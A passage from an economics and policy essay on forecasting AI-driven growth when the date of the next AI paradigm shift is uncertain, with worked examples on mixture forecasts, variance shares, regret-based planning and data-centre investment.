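where s is the share of output that people invest, Y/K is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a dollar of capital goes with about 29 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out. If people invest a quarter of output, the formula gives growth of about 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent would require $1.40 of output from each dollar. A $50,000 computer that did $70,000 of work a year would reach that level. Chips go out of date quickly, and if a fifth of the capital wore out each year, the requirement would rise to $2.

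The $70,000 figure is the weak point, because once companies have millions of such computers, the price of the work they do will fall and spending will shift to whatever still needs people. The loop continues only if AI can also do that work, or if the few tasks left are unimportant. Explosive growth therefore depends on how close AI comes to doing everything, including manual work.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* uses a model called GATE to estimate how much automation explosive growth requires. In the model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, but growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does 30 percent of people's tasks and growth reaches 15 percent. Models with different assumptions thus give growth far outside the historical range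 at a similar level of automation, so the main remaining dispute is how fast automation will happen.

A high growth rate may still be temporary. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. Other inventions have longer-lasting effects because they lead to further inventions, as the dynamo did, or improve research, as the microscope did. The 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario comes mostly from rapid adoption. If AI turned out to be like the light bulb, that growth would fade as companies ran out of office work to automate.

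The historical case for explosive growth is that growth has accelerated before. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu argues that the economy grows much faster now than before the industrial revolution, and that farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers. Countries catching up with richer ones have also often grown by more than 10 percent a year. These precedents are weaker than they sound, because the earlier accelerations took generations and countries that catch up can copy existing technology. Matt Clancy, the economist arguing the other side, warns that a model becomes less reliable as conditions move further from those it was built to explain.

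Karger and colleagues report that Besiroglu and Erdil gave explosive growth about a 50 percent chance by 2100 if developers build AI that can replace labour broadly. Explosive growth is worth including in a plan that ends in 2036, but not as the central forecast. It is also the outcome for which a paradigm shift could matter most. Today's methods have perhaps a 35 percent chance of mastering manual work in unfamiliar places by 2036, and a new way of learning could remove that bottleneck, which keeps growth ordinary.

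### Sudden change from steady progress

The economy could also change abruptly without any shift in methods. Alex Imas and co-authors, whose work EconoTimes describes, distinguish between AI that is competent at individual tasks and AI that can coordinate work within a firm. Better performance on tasks such as writing, programming and mathematics may change wages and prices gradually and leave industry structure largely unchanged. How well AI agents coordinate affects how large a firm can grow, and once coordination passes a critical level, employment, wages and market concentration could change suddenly, even if the technology has improved steadily.

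A simple example, not taken from their work, shows how this can happen. Suppose a project has 20 steps that must all go right, and AI makes an error in 10 percent of steps. It would complete the project 12 percent of the time. If the error rate halves each year, the success rate rises to 36 percent after one year, 60 percent after two and 78 percent after three. A company that needs 75 percent reliability would keep its staff for the first two years and could replace most of them in the third. Companies differ in how much reliability they need, so the change would be more gradual across a whole economy. It would be most abrupt in industries where a few large firms use the same software and compete on cost.

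A forecaster who sees employment fall suddenly in 2031 should therefore not conclude that a new paradigm has arrived.

### Growth to 2036

We can extend the formula from Korinek and colleagues to the end of 2036 to compare the effect of a shift with that of adoption. They stop at 2030 for good reasons, so the results are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that by the end of 2036 today's methods affect 40 percent of people's tasks and make each instance of those tasks about 65 percent more productive. A shift would extend AI to another 30 percent of tasks, mostly manual work and work that nobody rechecks, with the same gain. We also assume that GDP rises 2.5 times as much as TFP, about the ratio in the three scenarios, and that growth without AI is 1.7 percent a year, which is CBO's forecast minus the growth it attributes to AI.

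Companies also need time to adopt the new kind of AI. Less than four years after ChatGPT came out, people were using AI in about 10 percent of the instances where it could help. For the seventh year, the modest scenario assumes 20 percent and the substantial scenario assumes 40 percent. The table uses 10 percent if companies can start using the new kind of AI in 2033 and 30 percent if they can start in 2030.

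| Average annual GDP growth, 2027–36 | Today's AI reaches 30% of possible uses | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift in use by 2036 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| New AI in use from 2033 | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| New AI in use from 2030 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 4.6% |

Bringing the shift forward by three years adds 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Raising the adoption of today's AI from 30 to 90 percent adds 1.5 points, about four times as much. The earlier shift would still add more than $1 trillion a year to the US economy by 2036, but a ministry with a limited research budget would learn more from studying how companies use the AI they already have than from studying when the shift will come.

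For a pension fund that plans to 2050, it would matter less whether the new AI arrived in 2030 or 2033, because companies would have had many years to adopt it by 2050 in either case. Whether a shift happens at all would matter more, because full adoption would add about 22 percent to GDP under the same assumptions.

The table's most doubtful assumption is that companies will adopt a new kind of AI as slowly as they adopted chatbots. Much of the delay comes from reorganising work around systems that do not learn on the job. An AI that could join a firm and learn its routines as a new employee does would need less reorganisation. In the table's middle column, a new kind of AI that comes into use in 2033 raises average growth from 3.4 to 3.5 percent. If companies used it in 60 percent of possible instances within four years, average growth would instead rise to 4.4 percent.

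## Combining the forecasts into one distribution

A finance ministry with a forecast for growth under today's methods, another for growth after a shift, and a probability for each possible date of the shift still has to combine them for use in a budget. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk researcher, argued in 2026 for forecasting first which kind of world is coming and then what happens within it, because an average of 8 percent growth may describe a world that nobody expects. A forecaster who gives even odds to 2 and 14 percent growth would get that average, but people who expect either figure would think 8 percent unlikely.

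Sarma and colleagues similarly advise officials to understand the model of technological change behind each forecast rather than average the forecasts. Some forecasters expect AI to automate its own research within a few years. Others accept that AI may advance quickly but expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later. Averaging the two dates gives roughly the late 2030s, which neither model predicts.

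But intermediate outcomes are sometimes plausible. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. The shape of the whole distribution therefore determines whether an average misleads. A mixture distribution, the weighted sum of the forecasts for each possible world, keeps that shape.

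### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. We assume that under current methods the economy grows by 2.5 percent a year, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across forecasts, so about two-thirds of forecasts lie between 2 and 3 percent. We also assume that a paradigm shift has a constant hazard rate of 8 percent a year. This gives a median wait of a little over eight years, which suits an advance about as large as the transformer. The rate is higher than the 5 percent a year that matched the earlier estimate of a 40 percent chance by 2036. Three years after a shift, growth rises to 6 percent a year and stays there.

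Because of the three-year delay, a shift affects output by year T only if it happens by year T − 3. The chance of that is

1 − 0.92^(T − 3)

For year 10, this is 1 − 0.92^7, or 44 percent. If GDP today is 100, GDP in year T is

100 × (1 + g)^(T − m) × 1.06^m

where g is growth under current methods and m is the number of years of faster growth so far. If the shift comes in year 4, faster growth starts in year 7, so m is 3 in year 10. With g at 2.5 percent, GDP is then 142. Weighting every possible date and every value of g by its probability gives the full distribution.

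| GDP today = 100 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a shift has begun to affect output | 15% | 44% | 76% |
| GDP with no shift and growth of 2.5% | 113 | 128 | 164 |
| Mean GDP | 114 | 136 | 219 |
| Median GDP | 114 | 133 | 220 |
| 10th to 90th percentile of GDP | 110 to 118 | 122 to 156 | 158 to 279 |

In year 10 the mean is above the median because the minority of possible worlds with an early shift raise it. By year 20 most worlds have had a shift, so the long tail is on the low side and the mean is slightly below the median.

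Murray's warning applies much more to growth in a single year than to the level of GDP. Mean growth in year 10 is about 4 percent, but growth that year has only about a 1 percent chance of being between 3.5 and 5.5 percent. The level of GDP depends on growth in all the years so far, and because the shift could happen in many different years, GDP can take many values between the extremes. GDP in year 10 has about a one-in-three chance of being between 130 and 142, close to the mean of 136. A ministry can therefore use the mean fairly safely to estimate its tax base, but not to describe growth in year 10.

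### How much of the uncertainty comes from the date

The law of total variance shows where the distribution's width comes from. Total variance, the square of the standard deviation, equals the average variance within the possible worlds plus the variance between their averages. Here, each possible date for the shift is a world, and we forecast average annual growth from today to year T.

If the date is known, the only uncertainty left is the half point on growth under current methods, which applies for T − m of the T years. The part of the variance that comes from current methods is therefore

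0.5² × the average of ((T − m)/T)²

Each year of faster growth adds 3.5 points, so the part that comes from the date is

3.5² × the variance of m/T

For year 10, the average in the first formula is 0.743 and the variance in the second is 0.054. The two parts of the total are 0.19 and 0.66. The second part, which comes from the date of the next paradigm shift, is 78 percent of the total.

| Variance of average annual growth | To year 5 | To year 10 | To year 20 |
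|---|---|---|---|
| From current methods | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| From the date of the shift | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| Share from the date | 28% | 78% | 91% |

In the first three years, uncertainty about the date of the next paradigm shift adds nothing to the range of the combined forecast. A ministry that forecasts only to year 5 should therefore work mainly on its forecast for current methods. Over 20 years, improving that forecast would hardly narrow the range, because most of the uncertainty is about when a shift will come, if it comes at all.

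Climate scientists have split their forecasts in this way since 2009. *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) divides the uncertainty about global temperature into natural variability, differences between climate models, and differences between emissions scenarios. Natural variability is the largest source at first. Differences between models are then the largest for much of the first half of the century, and differences between scenarios become the largest around the middle. Natural variability stays about the same size throughout, but its share approaches zero as the other two grow.

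The shares depend heavily on the forecasts used. To illustrate the same method, Karger and colleagues invented two forecasters. One gives a 40 percent chance of rapid AI progress and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it does not. The other gives a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 and 2.4 percent. Both are fairly sure of growth within each scenario, so which scenario happens accounts for 89 percent of the variance. The share was 5 percent for real economists, who expected a smaller effect and were less sure of growth in either scenario.

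The standard deviation of half a point in the worked example is also narrow. In the survey, the standard deviation of economists' growth forecasts was about 1.4 points when AI progress was not rapid. Using 1.4 points lowers the date's share to 33 percent in year 10 and 57 percent in year 20. Those shares are probably too low, because the survey covered five-year periods, and the effects of recessions partly cancel out over 20 years.

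The example also treats growth after a shift as known, at 6 percent. If that figure has a standard deviation of two percentage points, it adds a third source of variance. In year 20, the date of the shift then accounts for 50 percent of the total variance, growth after the shift for 45 percent, and current methods for 5 percent. Someone planning 20 years ahead would learn about as much from studying how a new kind of AI would affect the economy as from studying when it will arrive.

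### The same example with Lindy's law

Lindy's law can replace the constant hazard rate. The transformer is nine years old, so under this law the chance that a shift has begun to affect output by year T is (T − 3)/(T + 6).

| Chance that a shift has begun to affect output | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate of 8% a year | 15% | 44% | 76% | 89% |
| Lindy's law, nine years elapsed | 18% | 44% | 65% | 75% |

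The two rules agree in year 10 but differ by 11 percentage points in year 20, because the hazard rate under Lindy's law falls from 11 percent a year at the start to below 4 percent by year 17.

Mean GDP in year 20 is almost the same under Lindy's law (216) as under the constant rate (219). Lindy's law gives fewer shifts in total but more early ones, and the growth from early shifts has longer to compound. The choice between them matters more to a pension fund that would run short of money if growth stayed at 2.5 percent, because the chance that no shift affects output for 20 years is 24 percent under the constant rate and 35 percent under Lindy's law.

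### When the date hardly matters

How much the date matters depends mostly on how much a shift raises growth. The next table goes back to the constant hazard rate and changes only the growth rate after the shift. Its second column compares a shift in year 2 with one in year 7, which comes too late to affect output by year 10.

| Growth after the shift | Extra GDP in year 10 if the shift comes in year 2, not year 7 | Date's share of variance to year 10 | To year 20 |
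|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| 3.5% | 5% | 23% | 44% |
| 4.5% | 10% | 54% | 76% |
| 6% | 18% | 78% | 91% |
| 15% | 78% | 98% | 99% |

People who disagree about whether the date of the next paradigm shift matters may be disagreeing about how much the shift would raise growth. A ministry could ignore the date if the shift added less than half a percentage point, as in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues. If growth rose to 3.5 percent, the median economist's forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, the date would be a secondary question for a ten-year budget. If growth rose to 15 percent, which the extreme scenario reaches only in its final year, the date would matter more than almost anything else.

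The importance of a paradigm shift here depends on how much it raises growth above what today's methods would achieve. If today's methods alone raised growth to 5.5 percent, a shift that raised it to 6 percent would matter as little as one that raised it from 2.5 to 3 percent.

### Common errors

A forecaster can count a shift twice by adding it to a trend that already includes past shifts, such as those listed in Astral Codex Ten. Suppose a measure rose by 100 points in ten years, with 70 from steady refinement and 30 from two jumps. Someone who extends the trend of 10 points a year for another decade and then adds two more jumps forecasts a rise of 130 points, although the past trend implies only 100. A forecaster can detect this error by applying the same method from an earlier starting date and checking whether the results are consistently too high. GDP trends have a milder version of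 this problem, because they already include growth from computers, the internet and other past inventions. A forecaster should add only the growth an AI shift would bring beyond the usual flow of new technology.

Another common error is to build a forecast from the median date. In the worked example, the median shift comes after about eight years and affects output after about 11. A single path based on that date puts GDP in year 10 at 128, the same as if no shift were possible, although the mean is 136. Plotting the median growth rate for each year has a similar problem, because the line jumps from 3.5 percent in year 11 to 6 percent in year 12, when the chance that a shift has begun to affect output passes one half. The usual sign of this error is a sharp bend at one date in a forecast that is meant to treat the date as uncertain.

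In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord makes the same point with Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top human experts. The forecast implies a 28 percent chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that, and 24 percent later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would be unprepared for 65 percent of the distribution. Karger and colleagues warn against planning for the median if AI progress is rapid. When they pooled economists' forecasts for that case, the 10th to 90th percentile range for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 was 45 to 65 percent, compared with a share of 62 percent today.

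People also read scenarios as predictions. Ord notes that by the time Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, that year had become an illustrative early date and was no longer the point by which Kokotajlo thought such AI was 50 percent likely. Many news outlets still reported the scenario as a sharp prediction, and Ord expects some readers to dismiss its authors if 2027 passes without the events it describes. Averaging scenarios that have no probabilities is a less obvious version of the same error. The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues end with growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent, which average 7.7 percent. This is almost exactly Murray's example, and it assumes that the scenarios are equally likely, which Korinek and colleagues never claimed. Lehner and colleagues report that critics objected to an earlier climate chart of such an average because it seemed to show a best estimate,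 even though the average of several scenarios is no more likely than any one of them.

The error of using one hazard rate for shifts of different sizes is harder to notice. By Lindy's law, the median wait is nine years for an advance like the transformer and 16 years for one like deep learning. Suppose only the larger kind would raise growth to 6 percent. With constant hazard rates that match those medians, average growth in year 10 is 3.4 percent if the forecaster uses the 16-year wait, but 4.0 percent if they mistakenly use the nine-year wait. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) explains that asteroid researchers estimate a separate frequency for each size of impact, which avoids this error. These researchers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. AI forecasters have far fewer cases,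 but they can still list the past events behind a hazard rate and check that those events were as large as the one they are forecasting.

The pieces of a forecast may also contradict each other. If a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of 8 percent growth and an 80 percent chance of 2.5 percent growth, the variance is at least 0.2 × 0.8 × 5.5², so the standard deviation is at least 2.2 points. An overall forecast with a standard deviation of 1.5 points is inconsistent with those numbers. Karger and colleagues had to leave out 7 percent of economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29, and 38 percent of the general public's, because the overall range was too narrow to fit the person's own forecast for rapid progress. Some of these conflicts may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers.

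Combining several people's forecasts raises a similar problem. A ministry can take the median of their 10th percentiles and the median of their 90th percentiles, or it can pool their full distributions into a mixture. For growth in 2025–29, economists' forecasts gave a range of 1.0 to 4.0 percent under the first method and 0.7 to 4.6 percent under the second. Karger and colleagues prefer the first for accuracy, and cite research showing that a pool of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated. But taking medians can hide a split among experts. If half expect a shift by 2030 and the other half expect none before 2050, the pooled distribution has two peaks, and the ministry needs to see both. Ord suggests a mixture for dates like these.

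### Is the hazard rate too arbitrary to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case against using such probabilities in policy, though they write about human extinction, not growth. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases or with a well-tested theory. Without either, they argue, probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on the chart. Track records can't settle such disputes. One common scoring rule could need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that an otherwise perfect forecaster never gives a probability below 1 percent.

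The estimated hazard rate for paradigm shifts, 8 percent a year, depends on a few past events and on someone's decision about which of them to count. Errors in it will also be slow to show, because ten years without a shift would favour a rate of 4 percent over one of 8 percent by only about 1.5 to 1.

Paradigm shifts have happened before, and estimates of their probability differ much less than those for extinction. The estimates in the earlier section gave a 25 to 62 percent chance of a shift within ten years. These correspond to constant hazard rates of about 2.8 and 9.2 percent a year, which give a mean GDP in year 10 of 131 and 137. A forecast that leaves out shifts gives 128, which is below that range. Leaving them out assumes a hazard rate of zero, which is lower than any of the estimates and has no evidence behind it.

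Forecasting tournaments often use a scoring rule that imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this also encourages unsure forecasters to report the top of their range. The rule is therefore a good reason to avoid forecasting zero, but a poor reason to choose a figure such as 8 percent. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that a forecaster who is truly ignorant should default to Lindy's law. That removes some of the freedom to pick a convenient number, but the forecaster still has to decide which past event to measure from.

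A more careful sceptic could publish forecasts with and without a shift and refuse to weight them, as Korinek and colleagues do with their scenarios. This doesn't set the hazard rate to zero, and it works well in a research paper. But a budget needs a single revenue figure. If the ministry takes that figure from the forecast without a shift, it gives that forecast a weight of 100 percent.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to show how much of a probability comes from ignorance. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides nobody has seen. Lohn would put the Belief in rolling a star at one in six, because only one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is four in six, because the three unseen sides could have stars too. Someone asked for a single probability might say one in three, based on the sides they have seen, but that number doesn't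 show that half the die is unknown. Similarly, an expert who gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe may have strong evidence that it won't happen, or almost no evidence either way.

A ministry could ask its experts to rate the strength of the evidence for a shift within ten years and, separately, the evidence against one. Suppose they answer 20 percent for and 30 percent against, and assign the remaining 50 percent to ignorance. Belief is then 20 percent and Plausibility is 70 percent. If the ministry treats these as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, mean GDP in year 10 is between 131 and 139. Lohn cautions that Belief and Plausibility are not always valid limits, especially when experts contradict each other. The ministry would still have to choose a figure for the budget, but readers could see how much that choice depended on judgement.

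## Planning when the date is unknown

A labour ministry that wants to be ready for a new kind of AI could aim for the median date. If a shift has a 40 percent chance by 2036 and the wait follows Lindy's law, that date is 2041. But being late usually costs more than being early. Suppose each year without the right programmes after a shift costs three times as much as each year of running them before anyone needs them. The expected cost is then lowest if the ministry is ready by 2031, when there is a 25 percent chance that a shift has already happened. In general, the best date is the one by which the chance of a shift reaches

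e / (e + l)

where e is the cost of each year of being early and l is the cost of each year of being late. The median is the right target only if the two costs are equal.

The ministry cannot be sure of the 40 percent either. Estimates for 2036 ranged from 25 to 62 percent, and across that range the best date moves from 2036 to about 2029. Officials may also disagree about how harmful it is to be late. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) includes such disagreements about values in its definition of deep uncertainty. It advises planners to look for actions that would serve them well in many possible futures instead of trying to predict the future.

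### Choosing for small regret

Their method is called *robust decision making*. Analysts list the available actions, the uncertainties that nobody controls, the measures by which different people would judge the results, and the possible relationships between all of these. A computer then generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each of which combines one strategy with one future. For each scenario, the analysts calculate the strategy's *regret*:

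regret = result of the best available strategy in that future − result of this strategy

A robust strategy has small regret in a wide range of futures, no matter who judges it. Once the analysts have a candidate strategy, they use a computer to search for futures in which it fails. They then improve or replace it and search again.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. A strategy with fixed limits on emissions relative to output failed when cutting emissions was very expensive. A "Safety Valve" strategy, which relaxed the limits if they cost more than 1 percent of GDP, did better and had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. For another strategy to become the better choice, each of those 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, giving the 51 a combined probability of about 19 percent. When the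 analysts allowed for an unexpected advance in technology, the threshold fell to five times, or about 12 percent. They acknowledge that their model was too simple to guide real policy. But calculating a threshold like this is useful for AI, because people who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below the threshold.

A labour ministry can do a small version by hand. Suppose it can start a large retraining programme now, set up income support that begins automatically when unemployment reaches 6.5 percent, or wait. The table gives illustrative ten-year costs in billions of dollars, including both the ministry's spending and the losses displaced workers still suffer. Regret is in brackets.

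| Option | No shift by 2036 | Shift around 2033 | Shift next year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining now | 50 (30) | 90 (0) | 190 (40) | 40 |
| Automatic income support | 25 (5) | 110 (20) | 150 (0) | 20 |
| Waiting | 20 (0) | 160 (70) | 260 (110) | 110 |

Retraining costs $40 billion whether or not a shift comes. It helps most if the shift comes around 2033, because workers have time to finish their courses and gain experience. Automatic support costs $5 billion to set up and little more unless unemployment rises. Waiting costs nothing at first, but the ministry would have to pass a law and build a payment system after people had lost their jobs. Automatic support has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best option only if the shift comes next year.

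The ministry's cheapest option depends on how likely a shift is and when it could come. If the only possible shift is around 2033, waiting is cheapest only if the chance of that shift is below 9 percent. If the only possible shift is next year, the threshold is 4 percent. Retraining is cheapest only if the chance of a shift around 2033 is above 56 percent. The estimates of 25 to 62 percent cover any shift in the next ten years, so none of them puts as much as 56 percent on the years around 2033. People can therefore hold any of these estimates and still agree on automatic support.

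The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Lempert and colleagues warn against following it mechanically. A single very unlikely disaster can decide the result, and people can manipulate it by lying about how much weight they give each future. One check is to remove the most extreme future, in which the shift comes next year. The largest regrets are then 30, 20 and 70, so automatic support is still the best option.

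The ministry can also design a better option by setting up the automatic support and running a small retraining programme that it expands at early signs of a shift. If this option costs $32 billion, $95 billion and $155 billion in the three futures, its largest regret is only $12 billion.

### Deciding in advance when to switch

An expandable programme needs a rule for when to expand it. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for writing such rules and illustrates it with water management in the Rhine delta. Haasnoot and colleagues argue that a plan for one "most likely" future will probably fail if the future turns out differently, and that planners then usually improvise.

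In their method, planners first define success in measurable terms. For the delta, it meant no floods for 100 years and a water shortage no more than about once a decade. Planners then look for gaps between these targets and what might happen, list possible actions, and test each action in many scenarios to find its *tipping point*, where it no longer meets the targets. An action's "sell-by date" is when it reaches that point. Current policy in the delta would probably last about 30 years, and improvements to the existing system would add about ten. A rough date is good enough to plan with, such as an average of 50 years with a range from 40 to 60.

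Next, the planners draw a map like a metro map. Each action is a line, and each tipping point is a station where they must change to another line. The map also shows which choices rule out others. If the Dutch government installed bigger pumps to keep the water level of its largest lake constant, it could no longer raise the level to store more fresh water. The planners choose a few preferred routes, decide what information to track, and set the triggers for changing course. The finished plan lists what to do now, what to do now to keep later options open, and what to postpone.

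A trigger must come early enough for the next action to start before the tipping point. Suppose existing unemployment insurance becomes inadequate at 8 percent unemployment, and a larger scheme takes nine months to set up. If unemployment rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, the trigger must be no higher than 6.2 percent. If it rises by 0.5 points a month, the trigger must be no higher than 3.5 percent, which is below the normal rate in most countries. No unemployment trigger could then give enough warning, so the ministry would have to build the larger scheme in advance and use the trigger only to activate it.

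This problem is harder than the one Dutch engineers face. The sea rises slowly and they can measure it well, but a new AI method could take a ministry past several tipping points in two years.

### The owner of a data centre

Economists calculate the value of flexibility in the same way as the price of a financial option. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses the example of a factory that costs $800, cannot be resold, and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the flexibility is worth $86. But waiting loses the firm a year of sales, and if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately.

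A data centre can be worth building now even though a new method could need less computing power or a different kind. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and earns $3 billion a year for six years. At the same interest rate, the profit in today's money is $3.1 billion if no shift comes. If a shift would cut earnings to $1 billion a year and has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the expected profit falls to $1.8 billion. The expected profit becomes a loss only if the chance is above about 13 percent a year, and the highest estimate above implies only about 9 percent.

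Waiting a year would reduce the value of the project from $1.8 billion to $1.5 billion. In Pindyck's example the uncertainty ends after a year, but after a year without a shift, the data centre's owner would know little more about when one will come. The owner would face nearly the same choice again, having lost a year's earnings. Waiting makes sense only if important news is due soon, such as the results of the first large training run with a new method.

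Ordinary progress in chips may be a bigger danger than a paradigm shift. If competition from newer chips reduced the data centre's earnings by 10 percent a year, the profit would fall by $2.6 billion, twice as much as from a 5 percent yearly chance of a shift. According to SiliconANGLE, the three largest cloud companies had adopted six-year lifetimes for their equipment by 2023, before the huge investment in AI. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University told SpaceDaily that wear and obsolescence make six years "hard to sustain". If a company spreads the cost of $12 billion of chips over six years and they become worthless after three, it has to write off $6 billion. Old chips may keep some value, however. Fortune (2025) describes a proposal by analysts to link unused chips in homes, offices and universities into networks for AI, but the analysts could not tell how many chips people were already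 using this way.

Data centres could stay busy even if a new method needed much less computing power. Suppose the computing power and price of each job both fall to a tenth of their current levels. Demand for computing would fall by about two-thirds if customers then bought about three times as many jobs, but it would triple if they bought 30 times as many. Algorithms already become more efficient every year, and companies still cannot get enough chips. Deloitte expected running models for customers to take about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023. A discovery that made only training cheaper would therefore affect the smaller part of the market.

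The owner can gain more by making the longest-lasting parts flexible. Chips may last six years, but a building and its power connection can last more than 20. Suppose making the building suitable for other kinds of hardware costs an extra $0.5 billion and saves $3 billion if a shift makes such hardware necessary. Ignoring interest, the extra spending is worthwhile if the chance of such a shift is above 17 percent. The estimates above imply a 43 to 85 percent chance of some shift within 20 years. If only a third of shifts needed different hardware, the range would be 14 to 28 percent, which includes the 17 percent threshold, so it would be unclear whether to spend the money. This owner would learn more from studying which new methods could not run in the building than from another forecast of the date.

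### Advice written for AI

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the economist Anton Korinek (2023) described three futures: business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five. He gave each a probability above 10 percent. He advised governments to test their taxes, safety nets and financial rules against all three, and to have teams of experts regularly update the probabilities. He also suggested a small basic income that a government could increase if necessary. In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, he gave the US Senate similar advice and urged it to start building the administrative capacity to respond.

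In Korinek's model, wages rise at first in all three scenarios, and in the two with AGI they collapse only when AI can do nearly all work. A government that monitored wages could therefore mistake an approaching collapse for business as usual.

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues treats forecasts mainly as a way to build scenarios, as defence planners do for wars they consider unlikely. It sorts policies by how much they depend on timing. Technical experts in government and the ability to test AI systems are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different paradigm. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if it comes early, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it comes late. Policies should also respond to different kinds of evidence. Security policy should respond when a model first shows a dangerous ability, even if the model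 has not been released. Labour policy can respond to job losses and changes in wages, but governments need years to prepare the laws, budgets and training places.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan that assumes slow progress. One is AI completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks. At its recent pace of growth, METR's time horizon would reach two working weeks between January and August 2027. The other is AI automating more than half of AI research. At Anthropic, the share of this research led by AI had reached 26 percent by August. Both could happen soon without a paradigm shift, so they would indicate faster progress but give no direct information about the next shift.

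The same report later warns against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, and none of these milestones changed policy much on its own. People also disagree about what a threshold means once AI crosses it. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a capability trigger starts a review and an economic trigger starts payments. A review does little harm if the alarm is false, and people who have lost their jobs need money whatever the cause.

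In a Forethought essay, Toby Ord recommends preparing for a range of dates with a portfolio of work. The portfolio should give early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them, but it should also include work that takes years to have an effect. For example, if a book needs five years and there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord warns against two common reactions to the uncertainty. One is to pick whichever date is convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20 percent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to disappear, which will probably happen only when it is too late for a careful response. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early dates, while people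 who already work on AI risk may neglect late ones. For a labour ministry, this is an argument for continuing to fund five-year training courses alongside emergency income support, provided the courses would still be worth funding if their expected value were 20 percent lower.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) ties its proposals mainly to the unemployment rate instead of dates. At about 5 percent unemployment, it proposes investment accounts for every American, insurance against lower wages, and tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles instead of laying them off. At about 10 percent, it proposes longer unemployment insurance, payments for people who have used up their benefits, and rules to make companies replace workers more slowly. If unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, governments may need new taxes and some form of basic income, though the company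 does not yet endorse specific policies for that case.

A plan based on unemployment is especially useful when nobody knows when a shift will come, because it works whatever kind of AI causes the job losses. But Anthropic designed its measures for AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year. Governments also can't tell from high unemployment alone whether the change is temporary. Anthropic accepts that some measures that help in a short slump could do harm in a permanent one by tying income more closely to employment. A large change can also occur without high unemployment. In the "substantial" scenario of the 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues, unemployment reaches only 4.6 percent while labour's share of income falls by four percentage points. Anthropic advises governments to watch that share too, but gives no level at which to act.

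Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the framework, promises $350 million for economic research and a fellowship programme. The company would benefit if governments dealt with the effects of AI without restricting sales of AI, but the framework includes rules to slow displacement, and those rules would probably reduce Anthropic's sales.

### Signals of faster progress and signals of a shift

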